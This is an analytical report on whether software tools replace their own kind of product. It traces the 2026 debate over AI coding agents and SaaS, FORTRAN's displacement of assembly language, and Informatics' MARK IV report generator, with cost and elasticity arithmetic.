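# Have software tools replaced their own kind of product? The historical record and AI-written software

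## What it means for software to replace its own kind of product

Since the 1950s, programmers have built tools that make software cheaper to write or obtain. Compilers translate readable instructions into machine code. Program generators produce a working program from menus, forms or diagrams. Coding agents, the newest of these tools, are AI systems that plan, write, run and revise code over many steps towards a stated goal. People have repeatedly expected the latest tool to end the need for earlier software.

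Two essays from 2026 represent opposing sides of the current dispute. *Death of Software. Nah* (Sinofsky, 2026) appeared in February, days after the sell-off in software shares that Axios covered in *The AI disruption in software is here* (2026). It predicted more software than ever before, because demand for what software can do is far from met. Sinofsky is a former Microsoft executive, and his publisher, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), invests in software companies. *The SaaSpocalypse May Be Overstated, But It's Not Wrong* (Selland, 2026) followed in November. (The title plays on SaaS, or software as a service, which customers rent by subscription and the vendor runs on its own computers.) Selland argues that business software was expensive to build and cheap to copy for three decades, and that those economics have now inverted. He expects office programs for individual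 users to lose ground first and large company-wide systems later, one task at a time. He discloses that he is an enthusiastic customer of Anthropic, whose AI products he sees taking over this work.

The two claims conflict less than their titles suggest, and both could be right. Sinofsky writes about how much software the world will have, and he accepts that some companies will not survive. Selland asks whether selling one program to many customers will remain a good business, and he thinks that business will decline years before customers give up the copies they already use. Sinofsky's historical examples don't settle much, because cheaper programming did not drive the changes he cites in personal computers, online retail and streaming. His claim needs to be supported by cases where cheaper programming did drive the change.

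### Three outcomes

In this report, a product category is a group of software products, such as spreadsheets or compilers, that buyers treat as alternatives for the same job. The idea comes from competition law. In April 2000, the judge in the US government's case against Microsoft defined a market by its available substitutes. The judge's conclusions of law, which PBS reproduced, quoted an older ruling on products "interchangeable by consumers for the same purposes".

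The US District Court for the District of Columbia had already applied the idea in 1999. In the *Court's Findings of Fact*, it defined a market for operating systems on Intel-compatible PCs that excluded Apple's Mac OS. A PC owner who wanted Mac OS would have had to buy a new computer, peripherals and applications, learn the system and replace old files. Economists use the term switching costs for what a customer must spend or give up to change products. When these costs are high, even similar products are poor substitutes. Market boundaries can also move, and the court considered whether websites might one day host full lines of office applications. It concluded that this was not imminent.

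When people say that one piece of software "replaced" another, they may mean any of three things.

**Succession** means that one product replaces another while the category survives. Word processors are the classic example. According to *Computer Chronicles Revisited 85*, WordStar led on the early microcomputers, WordPerfect overtook it on the IBM PC, and Microsoft Word took the lead once most users had moved to Windows.

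**Category replacement** means that buyers stop getting a whole kind of product because a different kind does the job. For example, Microsoft stopped selling Encarta, its encyclopedia on disc, in 2009, when most people already looked things up on free websites.

**Absorption** means that a separately sold product becomes a feature of a larger one. Windows 95 included a defragmenter, a utility that gathers the scattered pieces of files on a disk, and the market for separate defragmenters "promptly died", according to Economides (2001) in *The Microsoft Antitrust Case*. Windows 95 also included fax functions, but Economides reports that the market for fax software survived and grew. He gives no sales figures for either market.

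Whether a case counts as succession or category replacement depends on how broadly the category is defined. Encarta merely had a successor if it is classed as an encyclopedia, but its whole category disappeared if it is classed as a program sold on disc. A workable test is whether a better product of the old kind could have won the buyers back. WordPerfect's owners had reason to think so and kept releasing new versions, but a better encyclopedia on disc would have done little to help Microsoft.

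The same test is useful for AI. Suppose a company cancels its subscription to Salesforce, a widely used system for tracking customers and sales. If it moves to a rival system with better AI features, that is succession. If its staff use a coding agent to write a system for their own use, custom software has replaced a packaged product, which is a different kind of thing. If the company's general-purpose AI assistant now keeps the customer records as one feature among many, the assistant has absorbed the sales system. A headline about AI "killing" Salesforce could describe any of these cases, but their consequences for other firms that sell such systems are very different.

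### What to count

Even with the outcomes kept apart, the answer depends on the measure. Word processing in the 1990s shows how far the measures can diverge.

Microsoft overtook WordPerfect in revenue early, but use shifted much more slowly. *Information Processing*, a magazine report from 1993, put the previous year's market at $1.7 billion, with 46% for Microsoft and 32% for WordPerfect, though WordPerfect disputed these figures. In 1996, The Christian Science Monitor's *WordPerfect Tries For a Comeback* still put WordPerfect at about 20 million users and Word at 35 million. People who have already paid for a program and learned it can keep using it for years without appearing in sales figures.

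Unit sales can also mislead. The same newspaper article reported that sales of stand-alone word processors were falling by 51% in early 1996, while unit sales of office suites, which bundle a word processor with a spreadsheet and other programs, were growing by 12%. Counting only stand-alone word processors would have shown a collapse, although people were writing as much as ever. Copies that come with new computers, by contrast, inflate the count. Liebowitz and Margolis found in *Network Effects and the Microsoft Case* that such copies made up about 30% of office suites sold in 1996 and 1997 but less than 10% of the revenue. Market statistics count each of these copies as a purchase and a user, although the computer's owner may never open the program.

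Bundling also makes prices hard to compare. The Register's *MS pushes prices down, not up, claims study* (1999) reported figures from Liebowitz and Margolis in which the American price of a word processor fell from $130 in 1992 to $46 in 1997. It objected that much of the fall came from selling programs in bundles, and that a customer would have struggled to buy Word by itself for $46.

Counting vendors gives the bleakest picture, because nearly every word-processing product disappeared even as the category flourished. In the mid-1980s PC Magazine reviewed 57 word-processing packages for the IBM PC and its clones, according to a timeline from the IEEE Computer Society. Today Microsoft and Google effectively have the commercial market to themselves, according to *Computer Chronicles Revisited 85*.

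Two of these measures can move in opposite directions for the same product. In an invented example, a publisher sells 100,000 copies of an invoicing program for small firms at $200 each in the first year, taking in $20 million. Five years later, it sells 250,000 copies at $50 each, taking in $12.5 million. Unit sales have risen by 150%, but revenue has fallen by 37.5%. The publisher's shareholders would see a product in decline, even though shopkeepers who could never justify spending $200 can now buy it. This would count as a success under Sinofsky's prediction of more software, but as a warning under Selland's argument about vendors.

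The remaining measure is the number of people employed, which is the only one that reliably captures software nobody sells. When a bank's own programmers write its loan system, there is no sale, price or market share to record, and the main evidence of the work is on the payroll. If a clerk at the bank has an AI system write the next program, the work may not show up on the payroll either. A fall in a category's sales therefore doesn't reveal whether customers stopped doing the task or started doing it with programs of their own.

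### Why packaged software exists

The bank's software was custom software, which is written for one organisation by its own staff or a contractor. Packaged software is sold in the same form to many customers. Lerner (2026), in *The end of enterprise software*, compares the two to a tailored shirt and a shirt off the rack. The tailored shirt fits, but a factory can make shirts far more cheaply.

In software the factory's advantage is extreme. Developing a program takes a great deal of skilled labour, and the cost is what economists call sunk: as the District Court noted, a firm cannot recover the resources and put them to another use. Copying the finished program costs next to nothing. If development costs F, each additional customer costs c, and there are n customers, then the average cost per customer is

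F/n + c

A program might cost $10 million to develop and $1 per customer to supply. The average cost per customer would be just over $10 million with one customer, $10,001 with 1,000, and $101 with 100,000. If each customer had its own version developed instead, each would pay just over $10 million. *Software companies buying software* (2026), drawing on experience at the music company Spotify, argues that it is wasteful for 1,000 companies to build the same thing when one shared component would serve them all.

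SaaS changes the terms of the sale more than it changes this arithmetic. *SaaS Was Never About the Software* explains that customers now pay a subscription, often priced per user ("per seat"), instead of buying a licence outright. The vendor now also pays to run the program, so c is larger than the price of a disc, but it has still been modest.

The median listed SaaS company kept about 75 cents of every dollar of revenue as gross profit, according to *The End of Rationing* (Saurav, 2026).

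An organisation that needs a program faces a make-or-buy decision. It can pay a vendor and adapt its habits to a product designed for everyone, or it can pay to write and maintain its own program. The Phoenix Architecture's *SaaS Isn't Dead. Sameness Is* (2026) gives the example of a company with an unusual way of selling. In the past, building its own sales system would have meant paying for developers, designers, security, hosting, upgrades, support and years of maintenance, and the result would probably have been worse than Salesforce. So the company bought Salesforce and changed how it sold.

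Buyers also get more than code. As INSEAD Knowledge points out, a large firm that rents its personnel software is paying partly to transfer risk, because the vendor holds the security certifications and can be sued if data leaks.

Maintenance is the easiest of these costs to overlook. In *The Minimum Viable Unit of Saleable Software*, Leach (2026), who somewhat distrusts LinkedIn, retells a post from the site about a company that paid $400 a month for the task tracker Jira and had its team build a replacement with AI. This saves $4,800 a year in fees. If a programmer costs the company $200,000 a year, or about $800 per working day, six days of repairs and improvements a year cancel the saving.

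Saurav gives the fullest account of what it would mean for these economics to invert. In this account, building software has become cheap, while running it has become expensive because a product that calls an AI model incurs a real cost with each use. Suppose that F in the earlier example falls from $10 million to $200,000 and c rises from $1 to $40. The average cost is now $240 with 1,000 customers and $42 with 100,000. Growing a hundredfold used to cut the average cost by 99%, and now cuts it by about 83%, so large vendors lose much of their advantage over small ones. But "inverted" is too strong for software in general, since a program that doesn't call an AI model still costs almost nothing to copy, even if AI wrote it.

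Even when software is cheap to build, the vendor may still be able to supply it for less than the customer would spend building it. In the example, a customer building alone would spend $200,000 on something the vendor can supply for $42. Building is the better choice only if the customer needs a small part of the product, gains a lot from a close fit, or faces a price far above the vendor's cost. Such high prices are common enough in software to matter, and even a customer who never builds can use the threat of building to bargain.

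Immerman and Rodriguez (2026), in *Good news*, also published by a16z, reply that the value never lay in the code; otherwise free open-source programs or cheap foreign labour would have put the big vendors out of business years ago. The open-source half of that argument is weaker than it looks, because a free program written for everyone fits a particular company no better than a paid one does. Its availability therefore never showed what customers would do if closely fitting software became cheap. Immerman and Rodriguez do concede that AI lowers switching costs and that some vendors will lose customers as a result.

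### The choice of cases

The cases below range from the compilers of the 1950s to the coding agents of 2026. Some products almost disappeared, and others were only partly replaced. In one case, the program generators of the 1980s, the promised replacement did not happen. The cases are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a rate of replacement.

The records are also uneven. A product that failed within a year or two leaves few reviews and fewer sales figures. Liebowitz and Margolis had no detailed data even for the first years of the PC spreadsheet, a famous market. Even product counts can be disputed. The District Court credited Windows with more than 70,000 applications, but the Cato Institute, a think tank critical of the government's case, objected that the overwhelming majority were versions of other programs, no longer existed or were out of date. The products that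 historians can follow tend to have many users, and such products are usually hard to switch away from. The surviving record therefore probably makes software look harder to replace than it was.

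## Compilers and hand-written assembly code

A computer's processor can carry out only very simple instructions, such as copying a number from memory or adding another number to it. Each instruction is a number, and each type of computer has its own set of instructions. In the early 1950s most programmers wrote in assembly language, which used short names such as STO (for "store") instead of the numbers. A program called an assembler converted each line into one instruction. Programmers had to look up far fewer numbers this way, but they still had to plan every step.

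A compiler does much of that planning. It accepts statements that look like ordinary algebra and, according to IBM's *Programmers Primer for FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (1957), usually turns each one into several machine instructions. FORTRAN, short for "formula translation", was IBM's compiler for its 704 computer. Backus, Beeber and colleagues, in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, introduced it with a statement that finds one root of a quadratic equation:

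`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

One asterisk means "multiply", two mean "raise to a power", and SQRTF takes a square root. The table shows one way to write the same calculation in 704 assembly language, written by hand as an illustration rather than taken from the compiler's output. The machine did its arithmetic in two registers, the accumulator and the MQ. HALF and PROD are places in memory for intermediate results, and TWO holds the number 2.0.

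| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| CLA B | Put B in the accumulator |
| FDP TWO | Divide by 2, leaving the answer in the MQ |
| STQ HALF | Save the answer as HALF |
| LDQ A | Put A in the MQ |
| FMP C | Multiply by C, leaving the answer in the accumulator |
| STO PROD | Save the answer as PROD |
| LDQ HALF | Put HALF in the MQ |
| FMP HALF | Multiply by HALF, which squares it |
| FSB PROD | Subtract PROD |
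| TSX SQRT,4 | Run the square-root routine from the library |
| FSB HALF | Subtract HALF |
| FDP A | Divide by A, leaving the answer in the MQ |
| STQ ROOT | Save the answer as ROOT |

One statement has become thirteen instructions, not counting those inside the square-root routine. A programmer who forgets which register holds an answer will get the wrong root, probably without any warning.

Sheridan's *The Arithmetic Translator-Compiler of the IBM FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* describes how the compiler handled such formulas. It first added parentheses to make the order of operations explicit. It then broke the formula into small steps, each with an operation, something to operate on and a number for its place in the order. It removed duplicate steps, so that it calculated B/2 only once, and rearranged the rest to avoid unnecessary memory accesses. Finally, it wrote assembly code. The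 last of the compiler's six parts was a fairly conventional assembler, the kind of tool the compiler was competing with.

### The cost of programming

The motive was economic. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981), who led the FORTRAN project, recalled that the programmers at a computer centre usually cost at least as much as the computer, and that debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. He calculated that programming and debugging accounted for up to three quarters of the cost of operating a computer, which is the share when the programmers and the computer cost the same and debugging takes half the computer's time. He expected the share to rise as computers became cheaper.

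Earlier tools had made programming easier, but they slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten, so the extra machine time offset much of the labour they saved. Backus's group believed that few people would accept FORTRAN if its programs ran at only half the speed of hand-written ones, so they put most of their effort into making the compiler produce fast programs and regarded the language design as the easy part. The work took about 18 person-years, and for most of the project they told customers that the compiler would be ready in about six months.

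The FORTRAN group also promised too much. Its 1954 report said that FORTRAN should "virtually eliminate coding and debugging", a prediction Backus later called hopelessly optimistic. Customers who heard the group's talks were mostly sceptical. In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus describes the sceptics as a "priesthood" guarding its mysteries from ordinary people. He was describing people who had doubted him, and who had already heard glowing descriptions of several clumsy systems.

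### What the first users found

IBM distributed its FORTRAN compiler to all 704 sites from April 1957, and its spread is recorded in usage reports, not sales. Backus's November 1958 conference paper, *Automatic Programming*, reported a survey of 26 sites from that April. Over half of them used FORTRAN for more than half of their problems, and almost all used it for some. By then about sixty sites were equipped to run it. Based on recent reports, Backus thought FORTRAN was producing over half of the machine instructions written for these sites' computers.

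His cost figure came from the Service Bureau Corporation, an IBM subsidiary that wrote programs under contract and kept careful records. Its average cost per working instruction with FORTRAN was about a quarter of the cost with assembly language. Programs were about the same length either way, so the cost of programming and debugging a given job also fell to about a quarter.

Together, the two figures make the switch to FORTRAN look less complete. If exactly half of the instructions came from FORTRAN and each cost a quarter as much as one written in assembly language, assembly language would still have taken 80% of the money spent on programming. These sites could have produced most of their instructions with FORTRAN while their programmers still spent most of their time on assembly language.

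The 4-to-1 figure has weaknesses. The Service Bureau compared different jobs instead of writing the same job twice, and its programmers may have chosen FORTRAN for the jobs that suited it. Most other sites could not provide accurate cost information. The best-documented single job suggests a larger saving. A programmer who had taken a one-day course wrote 47 statements in four hours, and the compiler turned them into about 1,000 instructions. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days. Backus and colleagues warned that a single case picked by a system's own authors is seldom a good guide.

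A customer's account is more useful. In *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks*, Ryckman, who had supervised computer operations at the General Motors Research Laboratories, recalled FORTRAN's arrival there some twenty years earlier. The laboratories had 15 to 20 full-time programmers and more work than they could handle. Within eight months, FORTRAN programs made up 40% of the load on the 704. Some were conversions of older assembly programs, but more came from groups outside the programming staff, whose members had learned to write their own.

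The laboratories' own studies found that FORTRAN cut the effort of programming and coding by a factor of between 5 and 10, not counting the time spent working out what the program should do. The total cost of producing a program fell less, by a factor of about 2.5 over a large set of programs. That cost included computer time for compiling and testing, which presumably shrank less than the labour did. Ryckman also estimated that the workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have if the programming staff had kept using assembly language.

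He added that the savings mattered less in practice than in theory, because programs became larger and more complex. Engineers used part of the savings to write more ambitious programs, so nobody could compare the old and new costs directly anymore.

### When lower prices raise total spending

Whether cheaper programming means more or less spending on programming depends on how strongly people respond to the lower price. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity demanded rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is a constant e, then the quantity Q depends on the price P as follows:

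Q = k × P^(−e)

The constant k reflects the size of the market. Total spending is price times quantity, or k × P^(1−e). If the price falls to 1/r of its old level, the quantity is multiplied by r^e and spending by r^(e−1), so spending rises only if e is greater than 1. The table applies this to a 2.5-fold fall in cost, like the one at General Motors.

| Elasticity (e) | Quantity is multiplied by | Spending is multiplied by |
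|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 6.25 | 2.5 |

In every row, people get more software than before, but in the first row they spend over a third less on it, as the buyers of the invoicing program did in the earlier example.

Demand must respond more strongly to price to maintain employment than to maintain spending. If each program needs a fifth of the labour, the number of programs must rise fivefold to keep the same number of people employed. With a 2.5-fold fall in price, this requires an elasticity of about 1.8. If labour per program falls tenfold, the same fall in price requires an elasticity of about 2.5. These thresholds are somewhat too high for General Motors, because its effort figures excluded time spent analysing the problem, which FORTRAN did little to reduce.

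The threefold increase that Ryckman reported was in the workload's rate of growth, not its size. Suppose the workload would have grown by 10% in a year with assembly language and grew by 30% with FORTRAN. At the end of the year it would be only 18% larger than it would otherwise have been. With a 2.5-fold fall in cost, that implies an elasticity of about 0.2. If the workload itself had tripled, the elasticity would have been 1.2, and total spending would have risen.

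Even a correct figure for the size of the workload wouldn't establish whether e was above or below 1. Ryckman derived his estimate from measurements of programmer productivity, so it mainly describes how much more the laboratories could write, while elasticity concerns how much more people want at a lower price. Some of the growth probably came from requests that were already waiting, since General Motors had a programming bottleneck before 1957. The laboratories also trained many new people to program at the same time, and a unit of computer load isn't a fixed quantity of software when programs keep getting larger. The General Motors record is still good evidence that demand for programs was far from exhausted.

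### Where assembly language survived

FORTRAN II replaced assembly code for virtually all application programming at General Motors' laboratories. The first version of FORTRAN had been impractical for programs of more than 300 to 400 statements, but FORTRAN II, which IBM released in 1958, let programmers compile a large program in separate pieces. A better assembler could hardly have reversed this change, because programmers would still have had to write out every step. For these users, this was category replacement. FORTRAN's later decline there was succession. After rising to almost 100% of the laboratories' computing, it lost about half of that to PL/I, a newer language with its own compilers.

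Scientific laboratories adopted compilers most readily. Backus noted in 1958 that the languages then available for commercial data processing were often too rigid, and that fast programs mattered even more in that field than in scientific computing. Business programmers had no widely used language of their own until COBOL in the 1960s.

Assembly language was still common 35 years after FORTRAN appeared. *Ada last place in programming language census*, a Usenet post by an advocate of the language Ada, reported the results of an August 1992 reader survey by the trade newspaper Computerworld. The survey counted 309,163 readers involved with assembler, compared with 405,325 for COBOL and 266,912 for FORTRAN. "Involved" could mean managing programmers or buying products, and someone who looked after one old program counted as much as someone who wrote assembly code all day. The survey is therefore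 weak evidence of how much new assembly code people were writing, but it suggests that organisations kept a great deal of old assembly code running.

Compilers also left room for hand-written code. A FORTRAN II program could call a routine written in machine language, which was useful when the compiler handled a task badly. FORTRAN III let programmers mix 704 instructions with ordinary statements. IBM never released it generally, and Backus thought this feature meant that FORTRAN III would last only as long as the 704, since the instructions would not work on a different machine.

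Ordinary FORTRAN was not tied to one type of computer in this way. By 1961 it was available for seven IBM computers, according to IBM's *General Information Manual FORTRAN* (1961). An organisation that changed computers had to rewrite its assembly programs, but it could keep much of its FORTRAN. Compilers thus reduced the cost of changing computers as well as the cost of writing programs, and no improvement to an assembler could have matched that.

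The assembler mostly became a component used by compilers. Some modern compilers, including GCC, still produce assembly code as an intermediate step and pass it to an assembler that few programmers use directly. People still write assembly by hand for narrow purposes, such as the parts of an operating system that deal directly with the processor.

### The number of programmers

The programming occupation grew enormously, though it should have shrunk if compilers had simply done programmers' work for them. The Computer Boys, a website on the history of programming, starts from zero programmers in 1945 and cites industry observers who counted at least 100,000 in the United States by 1967 and believed that employers needed 50,000 more immediately.

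Forecasters nevertheless expected better tools to slow the growth. In *Computer Manpower Outlook*, a study for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues (1974) put the number of programmers at 176,500 in 1970 and projected 250,000 for 1980. They expected easier languages and packaged programs to moderate demand by reducing the hours of programming each application needed. Their projection for programmers and systems analysts together came to 49% growth over the decade.

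The table combines two American series because no single one covers the whole period. The first comes from Science and Engineering Indicators' *Science and technology employment, by occupation* (2006), and the second from the Census Bureau's *Information Technology Workers*.

| Year | Mathematicians and information technologists | All computer occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 4,000 | – |
| 1960 | 18,000 | – |
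| 1970 | 157,000 | 450,000 |
| 1980 | 317,000 | 781,000 |
| 1990 | 784,000 | 1.5 million |
| 2000 | 1,881,000 | 3.4 million |
| 2014 | – | 4.6 million |

Neither column counts only programmers. The first leaves out people with the job title of programmer, whom its source groups with technicians, and the second includes support staff. The number in the second column grew by 74% in the 1970s, well above the 49% that Critchlow and colleagues projected, but the column and the forecast don't cover similar enough occupations to prove the forecast wrong.

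Changes in job titles also complicate the employment record, because most people who write software no longer have the title "programmer". The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer Programmers* lists only 121,200 jobs in 2024, fewer than in 1970, and projects a fall of 6% over the following decade. The bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists 1,717,800 software developers in 2025 and projects growth of 10% by 2035. Together, the two occupations are about ten times the size of the 1970 programming workforce, so the fall in programmer jobs does not by itself show the decline that people had long predicted.

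Compilers were not the only cause of this growth. Computers became far cheaper over the same decades. About sixty sites were equipped for FORTRAN in 1958, and by the time of the 1974 study there were more than 100,000 computers. All of them needed programs, so employers might have hired many more programmers even if everyone had kept writing assembly language, though they would probably have struggled to train enough of them. The totals also exclude people like the General Motors engineers, who wrote programs but were not programmers by occupation.

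## MARK IV and custom-written business programs

Compilers made programs cheaper to write, but around 1960 a business still needed a separate program for almost every report. If a manager wanted a list of overdue accounts, a programmer had to write instructions to read the customer file, pick out the right records, add up the amounts and print the result. A slightly different list meant changing the program or writing another. According to *The Story of MARK IV*, a chapter in the company history of the software firm Informatics, this was true of both assembly language and COBOL. Programs also stored data in incompatible ways, so staff often had to re-enter the same data for a second program.

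Douglas Aircraft had an extreme form of this problem. Its departments had created more than 100 unrelated file formats, and in some files a programmer had to check three particular bits of the 26th word to find out how the data was arranged. John Postley described these files in a 1986 interview, the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John Postley* (2008). He worked for a small firm, Advanced Information Systems, and in 1960 he persuaded Douglas to pay for a single program that could produce reports from any of its files. The firm finished the Generalized Information Retrieval and Listing System (GIRLS) in 1962. By that November, Douglas had used it for about 65 retrievals in roughly five months.

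### From GIRLS to MARK IV

Postley's firm then wrote similar programs for smaller IBM computers, and a government customer paid for each one. MARK I served the city of Los Angeles, and MARK II served five other cities. MARK III held 78 facts about each of 20,000 parcels of land in Alexandria, Virginia, and the city used them to forecast how many schoolchildren it would have. MARK III sold badly as a finished product, and one salesman left after a year without selling a copy.

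By then the business belonged to Informatics. Its previous owner, Howard Hughes, had closed the parent company in 1964 and paid Informatics $38,000 to take over the staff and unfinished contracts.

Postley saw a better opportunity in IBM's new System/360. He expected its users to rely on IBM's operating system, which would let one program run at many companies without changes. He asked for $500,000 to develop MARK IV. Walter Bauer, the president of Informatics, called the poor sales of MARK III "a sobering fact" and suggested that the company invest about $50,000 and customers pay for the rest.

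Between November 1966 and July 1967, five customers agreed to pay for MARK IV on the basis of a specification alone, before Postley's team had written any of the code. Four paid between $90,000 and $110,000 each, and Prudential Insurance paid $51,000 and provided computer time. The total was $451,000, which Postley later rounded up to half a million.

Informatics announced MARK IV in November 1967 at a price of $30,000. Hardly anyone sold software as a finished product then. The main exception was Autoflow, a small utility from Applied Data Research that drew flowcharts of existing programs and cost $2,000. By February 1968, when the first customers accepted their installations, Informatics had 117 orders worth $1.8 million. The average order was only about $15,400, probably because customers paid much less for additional copies. Postley soon decided this discount was too generous and ended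 it.

### Forms instead of programs

Most business reports follow the same steps. The computer reads a file, updates it if necessary, searches for certain records and arranges the results for printing. With MARK IV, Informatics wrote the code for these steps once, and users supplied the details that differed from report to report.

A systems analyst first described the file, including the name and position of each item in a record. MARK IV kept this description in a "dictionary", so nobody had to repeat it for the next report. The user then filled in standard paper forms, and an operator punched the entries onto cards. The computer rejected any faulty entries, inserted the rest into its ready-made routines and processed the data tape.

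The table shows an invented request in simplified form.

| Part of the request | User's entry |
|---|---|
| File | CUSTOMERS |
| Select | BALANCE over 1,000 and DAYS OVERDUE over 60 |
| Print | NAME, CITY, BALANCE |
| Sort by | CITY |
| Total | BALANCE for each CITY |

To get the same report in COBOL, a programmer would also have had to write the procedure. The program had to open the file, test each record, sort the ones it kept, detect when the city changed, print the previous city's total and reset the total to zero. Postley insisted that MARK IV was not a programming language, because users described the result they wanted rather than the steps to produce it.

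He thought MARK IV had its greatest advantage when somebody asked for another report from the same file. A COBOL programmer had to modify a program that already worked, but a MARK IV user submitted another form. The computer could produce both reports in one pass through the tape.

The forms did not free most users from programmers, however. Frank Wagner, a senior Informatics executive, complained in a 1976 memo that programmers had gradually added step-by-step features that only other programmers could use. French employers advertised for programmers with MARK IV experience as prominently as for those who knew COBOL. Data-processing departments bought MARK IV, and Postley doubted that any other kind of department ever had. Later program generators came with promises to end programming, but by then many programmers regularly used MARK IV in their work.

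### How much time it saved

In 1965, while Informatics was still developing MARK IV, Postley claimed that the company's file systems cut the time needed to prepare a job by "50 or 100 to one" on average, and he thought 1,000 to one was possible. But in 1986 he recalled that his salespeople had described MARK IV as up to ten times quicker for some jobs. The time was saved in preparing the job, and the computer took about as long to run it as before.

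The 1965 figure covered the time from when a manager thought of a problem to when it was ready to run, which could include weeks of waiting for a programmer, while the later figure covered only implementation. That difference can't fully explain the gap, because in 1965 Postley also said that an hour of filling in forms typically replaced one to three weeks of programming. He gave no measurements for either figure, but the later, more modest one is easier to believe because he no longer had anything to sell.

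The difference mattered little to a buyer. If a report costs $3,000 to program in COBOL and $300 with MARK IV, each report saves $2,700, and the buyer recovers the cost of the $30,000 licence with the twelfth report. The next table repeats the calculation for other savings.

| Saving | Cost per report with MARK IV | Reports needed to recover $30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | $1,500 | 20 |
| 10 to 1 | $300 | 12 |
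| 50 to 1 | $60 | 11 |
| 100 to 1 | $30 | 11 |

A tenfold saving already removes 90% of the cost, so a better tool could save only a little more. Whether MARK IV was worth its price depended much more on how many reports a company needed. A company that needed one report a week would recover the price within three months, while one that needed four a year would take three years. This helps explain why MARK IV sold mainly to large organisations.

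### Spreading the cost of development

By the first section's formula for a vendor's average cost per customer, a package can be cheaper than a custom program that costs B when

F/n + c < B

The five sponsors of MARK IV show how this works even with very few customers. Development cost about $500,000, or $100,000 per sponsor. Postley had told his superiors that several large companies were already planning to write their own systems of this kind. A company's own version could have been simpler, since it only had to handle that company's files, but it would have been cheaper only if it cost less than a fifth as much as MARK IV to develop. The sponsors still paid about three times the later list price, though their contracts entitled them to royalties from future sales.

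A cost of $500,000 spread over 1,840 installations comes to about $270 each. Informatics spent more than $500,000 in total because it made 1,400 improvements to the product between 1968 and 1973. From 1970 it charged new customers $1,200 a year for maintenance and upgrades.

Informatics badly underestimated the cost of selling. A sale usually took six months to a year, and adding one salesperson who met the quota cost almost $200,000. According to *Other Software Products*, another chapter of the company history, Informatics considered selling other firms' programs for 25% of the price. It soon found that this was little more than half of what successful marketing required, which implies that marketing took up nearly half the price of a program.

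These costs limit what a package can replace. Suppose a package costs $500,000 to develop and $15,000 per customer to sell and support. The vendor needs more than 20 customers to undercut a custom program that costs $40,000, and more than 100 to undercut one that costs $20,000. It can't undercut a custom program that costs $15,000 or less, however many customers it has.

Postley priced MARK IV at $30,000 because that seemed close to what a customer would otherwise spend on programming to get started. He said the price had nothing to do with the cost of development. Consultants who surveyed potential customers recommended between $25,000 and $40,000.

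The table gives selected results from *The Story of MARK IV*, in millions of dollars. Informatics made the forecasts in 1968, 1973 and 1977.

| Year | Forecast revenue | Actual revenue | Profit before tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 1.2 | 2.8 | –0.1 |
| 1971 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| 1973 | 0.8 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 1975 | 9.3 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
| 1977 | 14.1 | 13.0 | 1.6 |
| 1979 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 1.2 |
| 1981 | 25.8 | 19.1 | 6.4 |
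| 1982 | 30.8 | 18.9 | 6.5 |

In 1968 Informatics expected MARK IV sales to peak within three years and then fall, but revenue from 1969 to 1982 was about $152 million, including some later products based on MARK IV. Profit was about $28 million, or 18% of revenue, which is modest for a product that cost almost nothing to copy, although Informatics reinvested much of its profit in the 1970s.

The number of customers is less certain. The chapter first cites more than 4,000 installations, but this figure includes descendants and optional features, so one site could be counted several times. It later cites over 1,840 for MARK IV and its descendants by 1982, which is a better guide to how many sites used them.

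### The objection inside Informatics

Informatics made much of its money from writing custom programs, often in COBOL, and MARK IV competed with that work. Postley recalled that other divisions objected when his staff wanted to help customers set up their MARK IV applications, because he was "taking their Cobol business away from them". The divisions insisted on doing this work themselves but, in his view, never learned how.

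Postley had a similar dispute with the division that ran customers' programs on Informatics' own computers. The division wanted to be the only service of its kind to offer MARK IV. Postley asked what share of the market it expected to win, and it said between 1% and 5%. He replied that exclusivity would cut him off from 95% of the market, and he won the argument.

Economists call this problem cannibalisation, meaning that a new product takes some of its sales from the seller's existing products. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow showed how it can discourage an established monopolist from innovating. A newcomer gains all the profit from a new product, while the established firm gains only the difference between the new profit and the old profit it replaces. Economists now call this Arrow's replacement effect.

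Suppose a new product would bring in $1 million a year and cost $800,000 a year to develop and sell. A newcomer would launch it and make $200,000 a year. An established firm that would lose $300,000 a year in profit from custom work would be $100,000 a year worse off, so it would hold back. If a rival were about to launch a similar product, the firm would no longer have this reason to hold back, because it would lose the custom work anyway.

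The effect on Informatics as a whole should have been weak. Its custom work for commercial customers brought in $11 million in 1975, according to *Professional Services to the Commercial Market*, in a market estimated at $1.2 billion two years later. At that share, about 1%, Informatics would have lost roughly $1 of revenue for every $100 of contract work that MARK IV replaced. Customers' own programmers did much of the other work that MARK IV could replace. Informatics also struggled to hire enough programmers, so it could probably reassign those who lost COBOL work.

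The managers of the custom-programming divisions, however, would bear the whole loss, while Postley's division would get the new revenue. Arrow's argument therefore explains their resistance better than it explains the company's reluctance to pay for MARK IV. The recorded reasons for that reluctance were financial risk, a shortage of cash, and the difficulty hardware engineers at Informatics' parent company had in seeing a program as a standard product.

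Protecting the old divisions did not win them the new work. Some of Postley's staff left to start companies that supported MARK IV users, and Informatics later bought some of these companies. Informatics' own custom programming for MARK IV users never brought in much more than $2 million a year.

### IBM's free rival

IBM had a competing product, the Generalized Information System (GIS), which it initially gave away with its computers. At the time, IBM charged a single price for a computer and its software, so customers could not easily tell what the software cost. Under pressure from the US Department of Justice, IBM announced in June 1969 that it would price hardware and software separately starting in 1970. IBM then charged a low price for GIS in the United States, though Postley said it remained free in Japan.

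He estimated that GIS had about a third as many installations as MARK IV at its peak, but he was not a neutral source and gave no count for GIS. *The Story of MARK IV*, also written from MARK IV's side, attributes the difference to GIS being less flexible and harder to use. Postley added that IBM listed GIS in a catalogue but made little effort to market it.

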